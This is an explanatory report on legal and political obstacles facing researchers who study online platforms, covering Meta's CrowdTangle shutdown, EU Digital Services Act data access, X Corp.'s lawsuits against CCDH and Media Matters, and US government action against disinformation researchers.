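Meta bought CrowdTangle in 2016 and for years encouraged journalists and academics to use it. It shut the tool down on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* (Ortutay, 2024) reports that dozens of organisations had asked Meta to wait until January. Meta said that CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture of its platforms and that a replacement, the Meta Content Library, was more comprehensive.

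Meta admitted only academics and nonprofits to the new library, excluding most newsrooms. *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) describes a survey the same coalition ran in May 2024, before CrowdTangle closed. Of 36 respondents from 34 organisations, 32 expected the closure to hinder their work. Eleven had applied to use the library and four had been admitted. The numbers are small, and some applicants may have been waiting for an answer. Respondents also complained that they could not follow individual public figures or download enough data to analyse with their own software.

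Meta later improved the library, but researchers who use it still see only what Meta chooses to include. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared the posts that test accounts saw on Instagram with those researchers could retrieve under Meta's rules, which excluded public accounts with too few followers. Meta has lowered the cut-off over time, increasing coverage, but it could raise it again.

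### Whether a general withdrawal is retaliation

When a company withdraws data from everyone, its critics lose the same access as people who study football or the weather. This makes retaliation a less likely motive but doesn't rule it out, because the company might accept the loss of harmless research to stop research that embarrasses it.

Financial pressure is enough to explain why Twitter raised the price of its data. A former employee told Reuters that the company urgently needed more revenue and lower costs after Musk's takeover, and anyone who paid, including critics, could still get the data. The price rise was disastrous for researchers, but retaliation is too strong a word for it.

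Meta's motive for closing CrowdTangle is less clear. Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool* argues that Meta closed it because what it showed was inconvenient. Journalists had used it to trace hoaxes and conspiracy theories on Facebook, and they were the main group that Meta kept out of the library that replaced it. Meta may have wanted to escape scrutiny, or to limit sensitive data to institutions with ethics boards and security staff. Without Meta's internal messages, the claim that it was avoiding scrutiny remains an allegation.

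Proving a motive would have done little to help American researchers anyway. The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, and no general US law required either company to keep supplying data. Where a law requires access, a company has to provide the data whatever its reason for wanting to stop.

### Europe's right to data

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 places special duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Article 40 of the act gives researchers two ways to get data from these companies. Both are only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or threats to elections, fundamental rights or public health.

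The first covers data that anyone can see on the platform, which researchers request directly from the company. Nonprofit groups and universities both qualify. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it. CAAD's *Meta sunsets Crowdtangle* notes that people nicknamed this rule "the Crowdtangle provision", after the tool that inspired it, which Meta later closed.

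The second route covers data hidden from the public and is open only to vetted researchers. They must meet the same conditions, and also belong to a research organisation such as a university and promise to publish their results free of charge. Vetted status applies to one project at a time. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the detailed rules for this route, mentions data on what individual users saw, experiments with new features and changes to moderation systems.

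A national regulator, not the company, decides which researchers are vetted. This regulator is the Digital Services Coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base. Many large platforms have theirs in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Researchers may apply through the regulator in their own country, but its opinion does not bind the Irish regulator.

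The regulator has 80 working days to send the company a formal request or explain to the researcher why it won't. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it does not have the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, including trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide suitable data. Commercial interests may justify stricter conditions but do not automatically justify a refusal. The regulator rules on the objection within 15 days. A company that still disagrees can request mediation at its own expense, but the regulator does not have to take part.

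These rules address much of what happened at NYU. A company can complain about a vetted researcher, but only the regulator can end the access, after investigating and hearing the researcher's side. The company also can't veto publication, though the regulator can require a confidentiality agreement as a condition of access.

### How the rules have worked since October 2025

Researchers could first apply for vetted access to platform data at the end of October 2025. A team from two Dutch universities applied the day the online portal opened, asking for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Team members Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don’t succeed* that the Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria.

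Some of the regulator's reasons were substantial, as it found that the two researchers had not adequately justified the data they wanted or shown that they could keep the data secure. But they also failed to prove that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. The researchers blame themselves for much of this, and say that an application needs a university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They had helped test the procedure in an earlier pilot, so a small group without lawyers and security staff would probably find it harder still.

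By 19 May 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications and were assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission held the roundtable with platforms to prepare for the first data requests, which suggests that no vetted researcher had received data after almost seven months.

The rule on public data is older, and the Commission has enforced it more actively. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) lists proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok, all over suspected failures to give researchers public data. AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025, and in October the Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok.

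On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026) identifies this as the first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission found that researchers could no longer collect X's public data independently and that X's own procedure for granting access was full of obstacles. X had 90 working days to correct this. The fine also covered X's paid blue checkmarks and its archive of ads. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called the fine lower than expected and predicted more tension with the White House. Later that month, the US imposed visa restrictions on several Europeans.

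### A right to data and a promise not to sue

Edelson asked Congress to require platforms to share public data and to create a legal safe harbor for researchers who collect data themselves. She acknowledged that a safe harbor would not give anyone data. It would have helped AlgorithmWatch most, since that group had data and volunteers and stopped only because it feared a lawsuit.

Facebook closed the NYU researchers' accounts without going to court, so a promise not to sue would not have kept them open. The researchers needed a technical safe harbor, which would bar a platform from closing accounts over good-faith research. Alex Abdo, one of their lawyers, asked for something close to this when he told Verdict that Facebook should add a research exception to its terms of service.

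Article 40 would have only partly helped the NYU team. It covers research on risks in the EU, so their work on American elections falls outside it. A European team could request Facebook's targeting data, but would again depend on Facebook to hand over all of it. Ad Observer was valuable because it got the ads from users, and its findings about the archive are a good argument for protecting that kind of collection even where researchers have a right to data.

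For Twitter and CrowdTangle, the right to data matters more than a safe harbor. A safe harbor might have let researchers scrape public posts after the withdrawals, but scraping is slow and a company can block it. Under Article 40, a company can close a tool but still owes qualified researchers access to public data. Commercial newsrooms, which lost the most when CrowdTangle closed, may not qualify because applicants must be independent of commercial interests.

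### Article 40 and AI chatbots

Article 40 has no separate category for AI systems. It can cover an AI feature inside a designated social network or search engine, and some of the 49 applications concerned such features. It covers a stand-alone chatbot only if the Commission designates the chatbot as a very large platform or search engine. The Act defines a platform as a service that stores users' information and spreads it to the public, which does not describe a private chatbot conversation well. A chatbot that searches the web fits the definition of a search engine better.

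Even then, Article 40 gives access only to data that a company already holds, and an auditor often needs to produce new data by testing the system. University researchers might obtain records of how often a designated chatbot gave users dangerous advice. The two auditors with 5,000 prompts and a small foundation grant might get only public data, which excludes most users' conversations. The company could still suspend their account.

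## X Corp.'s lawsuits against research groups

In 2023 X Corp., which runs the social network formerly called Twitter, raised the price of its data and sued two nonprofit groups, saying their reports had driven away advertisers. A federal judge in California dismissed the first suit in eight months, but litigation arising from the second, which X filed in Texas, was still going on two years later. The suits made different claims, but a critic's protection against a weak lawsuit in the United States also depends heavily on where the plaintiff files it.

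### What the Center for Countering Digital Hate published

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is an advocacy group with linked organisations in Washington and London. Its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, later went to court to prevent his deportation from the United States. CCDH studies hateful and false posts on social media. According to X, it also demands that platforms remove certain users and urges companies to stop advertising.

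In *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*, Judge Breyer (2024) describes three CCDH publications that X complained about. The first, from March 2021, blamed twelve people for almost two-thirds of the anti-vaccine content on social media. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, CCDH published an article disputing his claim that hate speech there had fallen. *Toxic Twitter*, published in February 2023, estimated that ten previously banned accounts that Musk had allowed back would earn the company up to $19 million a year from advertising.

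For *Toxic Twitter*, CCDH collected 9,615 public tweets from the ten accounts using SNScrape, a free program that runs searches through Twitter's search function and saves the results. Twitter's terms of service prohibited scraping without permission, and CCDH had accepted them when it opened an account in 2019.

For the two earlier publications, CCDH used Brandwatch, a service that companies pay to track what people say about them online. Brandwatch had a licence to use Twitter's data and had promised not to pass it on. CCDH was not a Brandwatch customer, but X alleged that one of Brandwatch's customers, a Dutch charity called the European Climate Foundation, had lent CCDH its login. X said *Toxic Twitter* also drew on Brandwatch's private data, but Breyer could find only one reference to Brandwatch in it, which was to a public blog post about advertising prices.

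X called the research cherry-picked. The $19 million figure was an upper estimate, and a sample of ten notorious accounts cannot show whether hate speech was rising across the network. X was well placed to make these points publicly because it held the complete data.

### The claims X brought and the one it left out

X sued CCDH on 31 July 2023 and added the European Climate Foundation as a defendant a week later. Two of its four claims were that CCDH broke its contract with X by scraping and violated the CFAA, the federal hacking law, by entering Brandwatch's system with a borrowed login. The other two, interference with a contract and inducing a breach of contract, were that CCDH caused Brandwatch to break its promise to X. X also sued CCDH's unnamed "supporters and funders", whom it intended to identify later. Breyer dismissed the claims against them as too vague.

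X said that at least eight advertisers had stopped spending after they saw CCDH's publications and that at least five more had put off planned campaigns. It asked for "at least tens of millions of dollars". It also claimed more than $5,000 for investigating how CCDH had obtained the data.

X did not sue for libel, although it accused CCDH of misleading the public. As a public figure, X would probably have had to prove that CCDH knew its statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true. CCDH argued that X could not prove this, and that X did not want to hand over internal records about the content on its platform. When Breyer asked X's lawyer about the omission, the lawyer said X saw it as a contract case and "we simply did not bring it". Breyer concluded that X wanted "to have it both ways" by collecting money for damage to its reputation without proving what a libel claim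 requires.

### How an anti-SLAPP motion works

CCDH asked Breyer to end the case under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets a defendant challenge a suit over public speech before the expensive exchange of documents begins. Judges decide these motions in two steps.

The defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech, or from an act that furthers speech, on a public issue. CCDH's reports clearly qualified, and Breyer held that collecting the data did too, because gathering news is part of reporting it. At this stage CCDH did not have to show that it had collected the data lawfully. X replied that it was suing over how CCDH obtained the data, not what it published. Breyer rejected this because each state-law claim required X to show damages, and all the damages X alleged came from advertisers' reactions to the reports. X's lawyer conceded at the hearing that X had not alleged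 any loss it would have suffered if CCDH had scraped the tweets and told nobody.

The burden then moves to the plaintiff, who has to show a reasonable chance of winning. If the defendant disputes only the law, as CCDH did, a federal judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they support a valid claim. Breyer ruled that X's allegations did not, and he struck the three claims under California law on 25 March 2024.

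A plaintiff who fails at the second step normally has to pay the defendant's legal fees. Goldman notes in *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech* that X will have to compensate CCDH if the decision survives the appeal. The amount would matter little to Musk, but the prospect of recovering fees can help a small group find a lawyer.

Breyer also wrote that X had sued "in order to punish CCDH" for its criticism, and perhaps to discourage other critics. Judges seldom say this so directly, and none did in the tobacco cases, where the motive for the subpoenas remained an allegation. Breyer inferred X's motive from its complaint and its lawyer's arguments, without hearing witnesses or reading internal messages, and an appeals court could disagree. But X's claims were legally defective and would have failed whatever its motive. The motive mattered most when X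 asked for another chance to rewrite its complaint. Breyer refused, partly because he suspected X wanted to keep CCDH spending money on its defence.

### Why X could not recover its lost advertising

Breyer gave two main reasons for rejecting the damages X wanted for scraping. One came from ordinary contract law, under which a person who breaks a contract owes compensation for losses that follow directly from the breach, and for less direct losses only if they were foreseeable when the parties made the agreement. In the classic example, the 1854 English case *Hadley v. Baxendale*, a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft, and the mill stood idle. The carrier did not have to pay for the lost profits because nobody had told him that the mill could not run without the part.

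Judge Breyer thought that when CCDH agreed to Twitter's terms in 2019, it could not have known that Musk would buy the company, readmit thousands of banned users and lose advertisers when someone reported on their return. X answered that its terms warn users that its policies may change. Breyer said that this reasoning would make every consequence of every later change foreseeable.

Goldman, a law professor who strongly supports the outcome, doubts this part of the ruling. People who sign a contract usually remain bound by it when circumstances change. Goldman thinks X's real difficulty was connecting its losses to the scraping, and suspects that another judge might decide differently on other facts. Arguing that the losses were unforeseeable would also be a poor defence for the two auditors with 5,000 prompts. They open their chatbot account to look for dangerous answers and publish them,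 so they can easily foresee that the developer might lose customers.

Breyer's other reason, from the First Amendment, would help them more. American courts do not let a plaintiff avoid the strict requirements of libel law by giving the claim another name. In 1999 an appeals court applied this rule to Food Lion, a supermarket chain, after ABC reporters took jobs in its stores and filmed how it handled food. Food Lion could not recover the sales it lost because of the broadcast without meeting the standards for libel. But Planned Parenthood won compensation for extra security from anti-abortion activists who had secretly filmed its staff, because it would have needed that security even if they had never published the videos. Breyer put X's lost advertising in the same category as Food Lion's lost sales.

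Contracted evaluators cannot rely on this distinction as easily. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers promised to keep a source's name secret, then printed it, and his employer fired him. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the newspapers from a claim based on their promise. Publishing the name was itself the breach, whereas CCDH's alleged breach was the scraping that came before publication. An evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement with an AI developer and then publishes its secrets would be in a similar position to the newspapers.

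X also offered to add a claim for the direct costs of the scraping, including new technical defences and staff time, which its lawyer estimated at dozens of hours, possibly over a hundred. The First Amendment would not block such damages, but Breyer found X's claim to them implausible. CCDH had used X's own search tool to collect public tweets from ten accounts, and its report had explained how. He distinguished this from large commercial scraping, which can slow down a website. A developer could make a better case against an auditor who sent millions of prompts than against one who sent 5,000.

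Companies can also set damages in advance in their contracts. In November 2024, X introduced terms that set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who views or collects more than a million in a day. Someone who accepts such a clause would struggle to argue that the damages were unforeseeable, though the 9,615 tweets CCDH collected would have been less than 1 percent of the daily limit.

### The borrowed login

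Anti-SLAPP laws are state laws, so Judge Breyer could not apply California's to X Corp.'s claim under the federal CFAA. CCDH had to defeat that claim with an ordinary motion to dismiss, which does not entitle the winner to legal fees.

The CFAA claim failed because X could not show $5,000 in qualifying losses. Under *Van Buren*, the loss has to come from technological harm, such as corrupted files. The data were on Brandwatch's servers, and X did not allege that CCDH had changed or deleted anything. X's spending on lawyers and on finding out what had happened therefore did not count.

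Judge Breyer did not decide whether CCDH was authorized to use the login, so his ruling does not establish that researchers may borrow one. Brandwatch, which ran the servers, might have had a stronger claim than X, particularly if it had needed to repair them.

The two claims about Brandwatch's contract failed too. CCDH had not persuaded Brandwatch to do anything, and Brandwatch did not know that CCDH was using its service. If Brandwatch broke its promise to keep the data secure, it did so before CCDH gained access. In a separate order, Breyer dismissed the claims against the European Climate Foundation because his court had no jurisdiction over it.

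### X's appeal

X told the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, that Breyer had turned a "garden-variety" contract case into a free-speech case, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. In the reply brief quoted in MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024), X said it wanted compensation for money it had lost and had never pleaded defamation or asked for damages for harm to its reputation. It also argued that Breyer's approach contradicted Supreme Court precedent.

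X's best argument is that people should keep their promises. MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers* quotes X's position that California law requires "promises to be kept" and that the First Amendment "simply does not apply". On this view, a user who agrees not to scrape, or a subscriber who agrees not to share a login, should be held responsible for breaking the agreement, whether they did it for research, journalism or profit. Otherwise anyone who planned to publish could ignore terms that bind everyone else. Companies that license data also need to stop customers from sharing it freely, so the argument is stronger for Brandwatch's private service than for tweets that anyone could read.

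But even if CCDH broke a promise, that does not mean it owes X for advertisers' decisions. X could have asked for an order to stop the scraping, or for the cost of any damage the scraping caused. Instead, it asked for tens of millions of dollars because of what readers did after they saw the results. *Cohen* helps X less than it might seem, because the newspapers in that case had promised not to publish something, and CCDH had made no such promise.

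Civil liberties groups want the Ninth Circuit to go further than Breyer did. The ACLU, the ACLU of Northern California, EFF and the Knight First Amendment Institute argue in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024) that the scraping ban is unenforceable against public-interest research. California courts can refuse to enforce a contract term if a public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it, and the groups argue that the state's protections for speech establish such a policy. Breyer did not need to decide this. If the Ninth Circuit agreed, researchers would have a defence even when a company could prove direct losses. The court would then have to decide who counts as a public-interest researcher, which is harder than deciding which losses a plaintiff may recover.

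The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 30 September 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges seemed sceptical of X, with one questioning its contract damages and another doubting that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. Judges sometimes ask the hardest questions of the side they end up supporting, so the hearing is only a rough guide to the ruling. The court had not ruled by early December, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. CCDH won quickly by the standards of American litigation, but has been a defendant for more than three years.

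### Media Matters

On 16 November 2023, Media Matters for America, a liberal-leaning media watchdog in Washington, published screenshots of advertisements from Apple, IBM and other large companies beside pro-Nazi posts on X. Several major advertisers stopped spending on X. Musk threatened a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and on 20 November X sued Media Matters in a federal court in Fort Worth, Texas.

X said that Media Matters had set up an account to follow only extremists and big brands, then refreshed the page until the advertisements appeared. This criticism is reasonable, because screenshots obtained this way show that X's system could place an advertisement beside a Nazi post, but not how often ordinary users saw such a pairing. Media Matters could reply that X had assured advertisers they were protected from such placements, in which case a few examples were enough to make its point.

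X's suit against Media Matters, unlike its suit against CCDH, directly challenged what the group had published. X claimed interference with its contracts and business disparagement, which requires a false statement. Media Matters therefore could not argue, as CCDH had, that X was avoiding the question of whether the group's statements were true.

The choice of court also helped X. Neither X nor Media Matters had its headquarters in Texas at the time. Texas has an anti-SLAPP law, but in 2019 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, held that the law does not apply in federal court. Media Matters could still ask for an ordinary dismissal, but Judge Reed O'Connor refused in August 2024, and the case moved into discovery. X demanded information about Media Matters' donors, and O'Connor ordered the group to produce it. The Fifth Circuit suspended that order in October.

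X's companies also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore, so Media Matters needed lawyers in three countries. Under X's earlier terms of service, disputes belonged in San Francisco, and Media Matters went to court there to enforce those terms 15 months after X began pursuing its claims. Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters’ Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025) reports that the delay worried the appeals judges who heard X's challenge in November 2025. Two years after the first suit, X and Media Matters were still arguing about where the cases should be heard.

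By July 2025, Media Matters had incurred about $15 million in legal fees, the *New York Times* reported. It had laid off at least a dozen employees in May 2024. Its president blamed the layoffs on a legal assault on several fronts but also mentioned rapid changes in the media business, so the lawsuits may not account for all of them.

Government investigations added to Media Matters' legal costs. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri opened investigations soon after X sued, and Media Matters went to court to stop them. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents about the group's dealings with advertisers and other watchdogs, including material from its litigation with X. The FTC said it was looking into whether groups had coordinated advertising boycotts. An antitrust agency can properly investigate this, since competing companies may break the law by agreeing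 not to buy from someone.

Media Matters sued the FTC in June. In August, Sparkle Sooknanan, a federal judge in Washington, blocked the FTC's demand and found that the group would probably prove retaliation. She relied partly on hostile statements by officials who now worked at the agency, and noted that Media Matters had already dropped some stories out of caution. In October, an appeals court declined to suspend her order while the FTC appealed. Her preliminary finding depended on evidence about officials' motives, which critics of private companies seldom have so early in a case. Media Matters also had a First Amendment claim against the FTC that it could not bring against X, because X is a private company.

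### Where anti-SLAPP protection runs out

About a dozen states had no anti-SLAPP law at the end of 2025. Some of the others protect only a narrow range of speech, such as statements to officials. There is no federal anti-SLAPP law, so claims under the CFAA, Section 1201 or federal trademark law are not covered in any state. Goldman says the country urgently needs a federal law.

Federal courts disagree about whether to apply state anti-SLAPP laws to state claims. The Ninth Circuit does, at least in part, while the Second, Fifth and Eleventh Circuits have refused to apply the ones they considered. They reasoned that federal courts have their own rules for dismissing a case and a state cannot add a stricter test. A company that can choose between California and Texas therefore has good reason to prefer a federal court in Texas.

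Even the Ninth Circuit has become less favourable to defendants. For more than twenty years, defendants who lost an anti-SLAPP motion in its federal trial courts could appeal immediately. A larger panel of the Ninth Circuit ended that right in October 2025, in *Gopher Media v. Melone*. A critic whose motion fails must now usually go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before appealing. Some Ninth Circuit judges have also argued that California's anti-SLAPP law should not apply in federal court at all. The new rule did not affect CCDH, which won its motion, but the next research group might get a less sympathetic trial judge.

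In April 2024 the European Union adopted Directive 2024/1069, its own rules against abusive lawsuits, and gave member states until 7 May 2026 to write them into national law. The directive covers research as well as journalism. A court must be able to dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early, and the claimant has to show that the claim has substance. Judges can also require a claimant to put up money for the defendant's costs, and can penalise abusive suits.

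The directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element. If both sides live in the country where the court sits and everything else relevant happened there, the national government does not have to offer any protection. AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin group that ended its Instagram study after a warning from Facebook, would probably have met the cross-border requirement, since Facebook's European company is in Ireland. The group would have had more difficulty showing that Facebook's claim was manifestly unfounded, because it had arguably broken the terms of service and Facebook had a plausible privacy argument.

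The directive also lets defendants based in the EU seek compensation in their home courts when a claimant from outside the EU brings an abusive case against them in a foreign court. The European Climate Foundation, a Dutch charity, fits this description, but X, an American company, sued it in California before the directive existed.

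## US government action against researchers of online platforms

A congressional committee can investigate researchers without the legal claim a company would need to sue them, as long as Congress could pass a law on the subject. In 2023 a Republican-led House committee began investigating academics who study false claims online. Two years later the State Department made such work a reason to refuse visas to foreigners or to deport them. Both said they were protecting Americans from censorship.

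### The Stanford Internet Observatory's election work

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, founded the Stanford Internet Observatory in 2019 to study how people misuse social media. Before the 2020 election, the observatory formed the Election Integrity Partnership with the University of Washington, the research company Graphika and a laboratory at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Staff and students looked for misleading claims about voting, such as wrong polling dates or invented stories about destroyed ballots. They logged and investigated each claim, and sometimes sent the platforms links to the posts. State and local election officials could also report posts through a nonprofit centre that received money from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

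In its final report, *The Long Fuse* (2021), the Election Integrity Partnership counted 639 tickets. It had sent platforms fewer than 5,000 links. They acted on 35 percent of these, usually by adding a warning label, and removed 13 percent. After the 2020 election, the researchers also counted all the tweets about the rumours they had studied, and found 22 million. Some critics later wrongly said that the partnership had flagged those 22 million tweets for censorship.

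Jim Jordan, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed Stanford in April 2023. He argued that the research was itself "the censorship of disfavored speech", a phrase that Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia quotes in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), a later ruling on the visa policy. The government may not use private groups to suppress speech that it could not lawfully suppress itself, and the investigators argued that CISA had done so. They had an email from the summer of 2020 in which an Atlantic Council official wrote that the partners had set up the project at CISA's request. Stamos had also said that CISA lacked the money and legal authority for such work and that the partnership filled the gap. Some of the tickets concerned jokes, opinions and accurate statements, many of them by conservatives.

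The researchers answered that the idea had come from Stanford students who had interned at CISA, and that the partnership chose its own cases. Anyone may complain to a platform about a post, and the platforms took no action on about two-thirds of the links. CISA was also part of the Trump administration in 2020, so it is unlikely to have joined a plot against Trump's supporters.

The email is good evidence that officials wanted the partnership, but not that they told anyone which posts to remove. Still, a platform may take a complaint more seriously from a group that works closely with a federal agency. Congress could reasonably examine this, though it could have begun with CISA's and the platforms' records before demanding a university's.

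### The cost to Stanford

Mount Sinai could ask a judge to cancel the tobacco companies' subpoenas, but courts very rarely block a subpoena from Congress because the Constitution protects legislators from lawsuits over their legislative work. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to stop a Senate subcommittee from obtaining an anti-war group's bank records, although the group said the subpoena was meant to punish it for its views. Someone who receives a congressional subpoena can usually challenge it only by refusing to comply and risking prosecution for contempt. Stanford first withheld the tickets, then released them after Jordan threatened it with contempt.

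Private lawsuits followed. In May 2023 Jim Hoft, who runs the website Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, a health activist in Louisiana, sued Stamos, Stanford and others, alleging that the defendants had conspired with the government to censor the two plaintiffs. America First Legal, founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, represented Hoft and Hines. In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that the Observatory and its researchers were defendants in three lawsuits, which had cost Stanford millions of dollars.

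By then Stamos had stepped down, and Stanford had not renewed the contract of Renée DiResta, the research manager. Stanford denied that it had dismantled the Observatory because of outside pressure. It said that the founding grants were running out and that work on child safety would continue. Boasberg attributes the Observatory's loss of funding and leadership to the inquiry, the document demands and the lawsuits.

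The two explanations can both be true, because donors are less likely to renew a grant when the recipient has become a political target and faces expensive legal trouble. No court has found that Jordan's committee acted to punish the researchers, so retaliation remains an allegation. Unlike the Medical College of Georgia, which left Paul Fischer to pay his own lawyer, Stanford defended its staff, but it did not keep the election research going.

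### What the Supreme Court decided in *Murthy v. Missouri*

The dispute over CISA and the platforms had meanwhile reached the Supreme Court. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users, including Hines and Hoft, had sued federal officials for pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana ordered many officials to stop and banned them from working with the Observatory and the Election Integrity Partnership. An appeals court struck down that ban, partly because the researchers were not parties to the case and might have First Amendment rights.

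In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the rest of the order by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring a case. To get an order against future conduct, they had to show that a particular official would probably cause a particular platform to restrict their posts. The platforms had their own rules and reasons for removing posts, and some had restricted the plaintiffs before the officials contacted them. Barrett also found that the trial judge had misread some of the evidence. For example, the judge had described a portal as a system for censorship requests, but Twitter had mentioned it after the White House complained about an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter.

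The court did not decide whether any official had broken the law, or when persuading a platform becomes coercing it. The three dissenting justices thought that Hines had standing and that officials had unlawfully pressured Facebook. The researchers weren't defendants, so the court did not rule on their conduct.

A month earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the court had unanimously restated the rule that officials may not threaten a third party to make it punish someone's speech. This rule protects social media users when officials threaten a platform, and it would protect researchers in the same way if officials threatened their universities or donors.

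When officials act against a speaker directly, the speaker normally has to prove that the Constitution protects the speech, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was the reason for the action. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing anyway. A judge found that Media Matters would probably meet this test against the Federal Trade Commission.

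### From foreign officials to researchers

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would restrict visas for foreigners who censor Americans. The law lets the secretary exclude a noncitizen whose presence could seriously harm foreign policy. He normally cannot base the exclusion on opinions or associations that would be lawful in the United States, but he can do so if he personally decides that a compelling foreign policy interest requires it and notifies Congress. The same rules apply to deporting someone who already lives in the country.

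In an internal memo, the State Department illustrated what it meant by censorship with government actions, such as threatening to arrest people for what they post on American platforms, fining the platforms, and detaining their employees. The department first used the policy in July 2025, against a Brazilian Supreme Court justice and several colleagues and family members, over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro.

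In December the department applied the policy to a much wider group. It told consular officers in a cable to examine the careers of people applying for H-1B visas, which technology companies often use to hire skilled foreigners. Officers were to look for work on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation, "compliance, and trust and safety", and to try to rule anyone who had done such work ineligible. Trust and safety is the industry's name for protecting users from abuse, fraud and harmful content. The department said in the cable that the policy covered every visa applicant, but that technology workers needed closer review, according to Dawn's *Trump administration orders enhanced vetting for applicants of H-1B visa*. A spokesperson told reporters that the department did not support foreigners coming "to work as censors muzzling Americans".

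On 5 December the European Commission fined X, and Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. An under secretary, Sarah Rogers, then recommended that Rubio find two permanent residents deportable. On 19 December he did so in the case of Imran Ahmed, the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which X had sued two years earlier. Four days later Rubio announced action against five people, whom he accused of leading efforts to coerce American platforms into censorship:

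- **Thierry Breton**, a former European commissioner, had warned Elon Musk in a 2024 letter that X could face penalties under European law.
- **Imran Ahmed** had led CCDH's research and its campaigns aimed at advertisers and platforms.
- **Clare Melford** led the Global Disinformation Index, which had rated news sites by their risk of spreading disinformation.
- **Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg** worked at HateAid, a German nonprofit that helps targets of online abuse get posts removed and take legal action.

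Rubio barred all five from the country and said he was ready to bar more people. Ahmed was already living in the United States and had received no warning. On 25 December a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked the government from detaining him.

### Why a coalition could challenge the policy

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued in March 2026. It has about 500 members in 47 countries, including CCDH and the Global Disinformation Index. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the coalition accused the administration of running a censorship campaign while claiming to fight censorship.

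An individual would have found it harder to bring the case. Congress requires most challenges to deportation to go through immigration proceedings and then the appeals courts, and it allows very little review of visa decisions. Earlier in 2026, the Third Circuit had held that Mahmoud Khalil, a pro-Palestinian activist whom the government had detained and was trying to deport, had to follow that route, although he said he was suffering harm in the meantime. Because the coalition has no visa and can't be deported, Boasberg held that those limits did not apply to it and that it could challenge the policy as a whole.

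The government replied that there was no such policy, that the May memo dealt only with visas, and that Rubio's decision about Ahmed was separate. But Rubio had written that the decision rested on the objectives of the May announcement, and Rogers had told Congress that Ahmed was a target of the same policy. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that the decision was based on the policy's objectives but not on the policy, but Boasberg saw no real difference between the two.

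The coalition also had to show an injury of its own. The government had argued that it had none, in a request to dismiss the case that Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026) summarises. Boasberg relied on sworn statements from the coalition's director, Brandi Geurkink, and from some members:

- **Research.** Noncitizen members would not put their names to the coalition's annual report on the state of their field. It could find no members willing to speak publicly about their work or the policy.
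- **Meetings.** Members living in the United States stayed away from the 2025 summit in Berlin because they feared the government would not let them back in. The coalition stopped holding events in the United States and split its next summit between two countries, at an extra cost of tens of thousands of dollars.
- **Association.** Several members asked the coalition to remove their names from its website. Many who still came to meetings no longer signed in or kept notes.
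- **Other work.** Staff who were advising frightened members had to set aside planned workshops on access to data.

One anonymous member said under oath that they were avoiding foreign travel and working only behind the scenes. Emma Briant, a British academic at the University of Notre Dame, said she was censoring her own writing and considering the risk of detention even when invited to speak within the United States.

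The statements are unusually direct evidence of a chilling effect, although they come from people who wanted the judge to suspend the policy. Fear is hard to verify, but a cancelled event or a second summit can be checked against records. The statements don't show how common such fears were among researchers outside the coalition.

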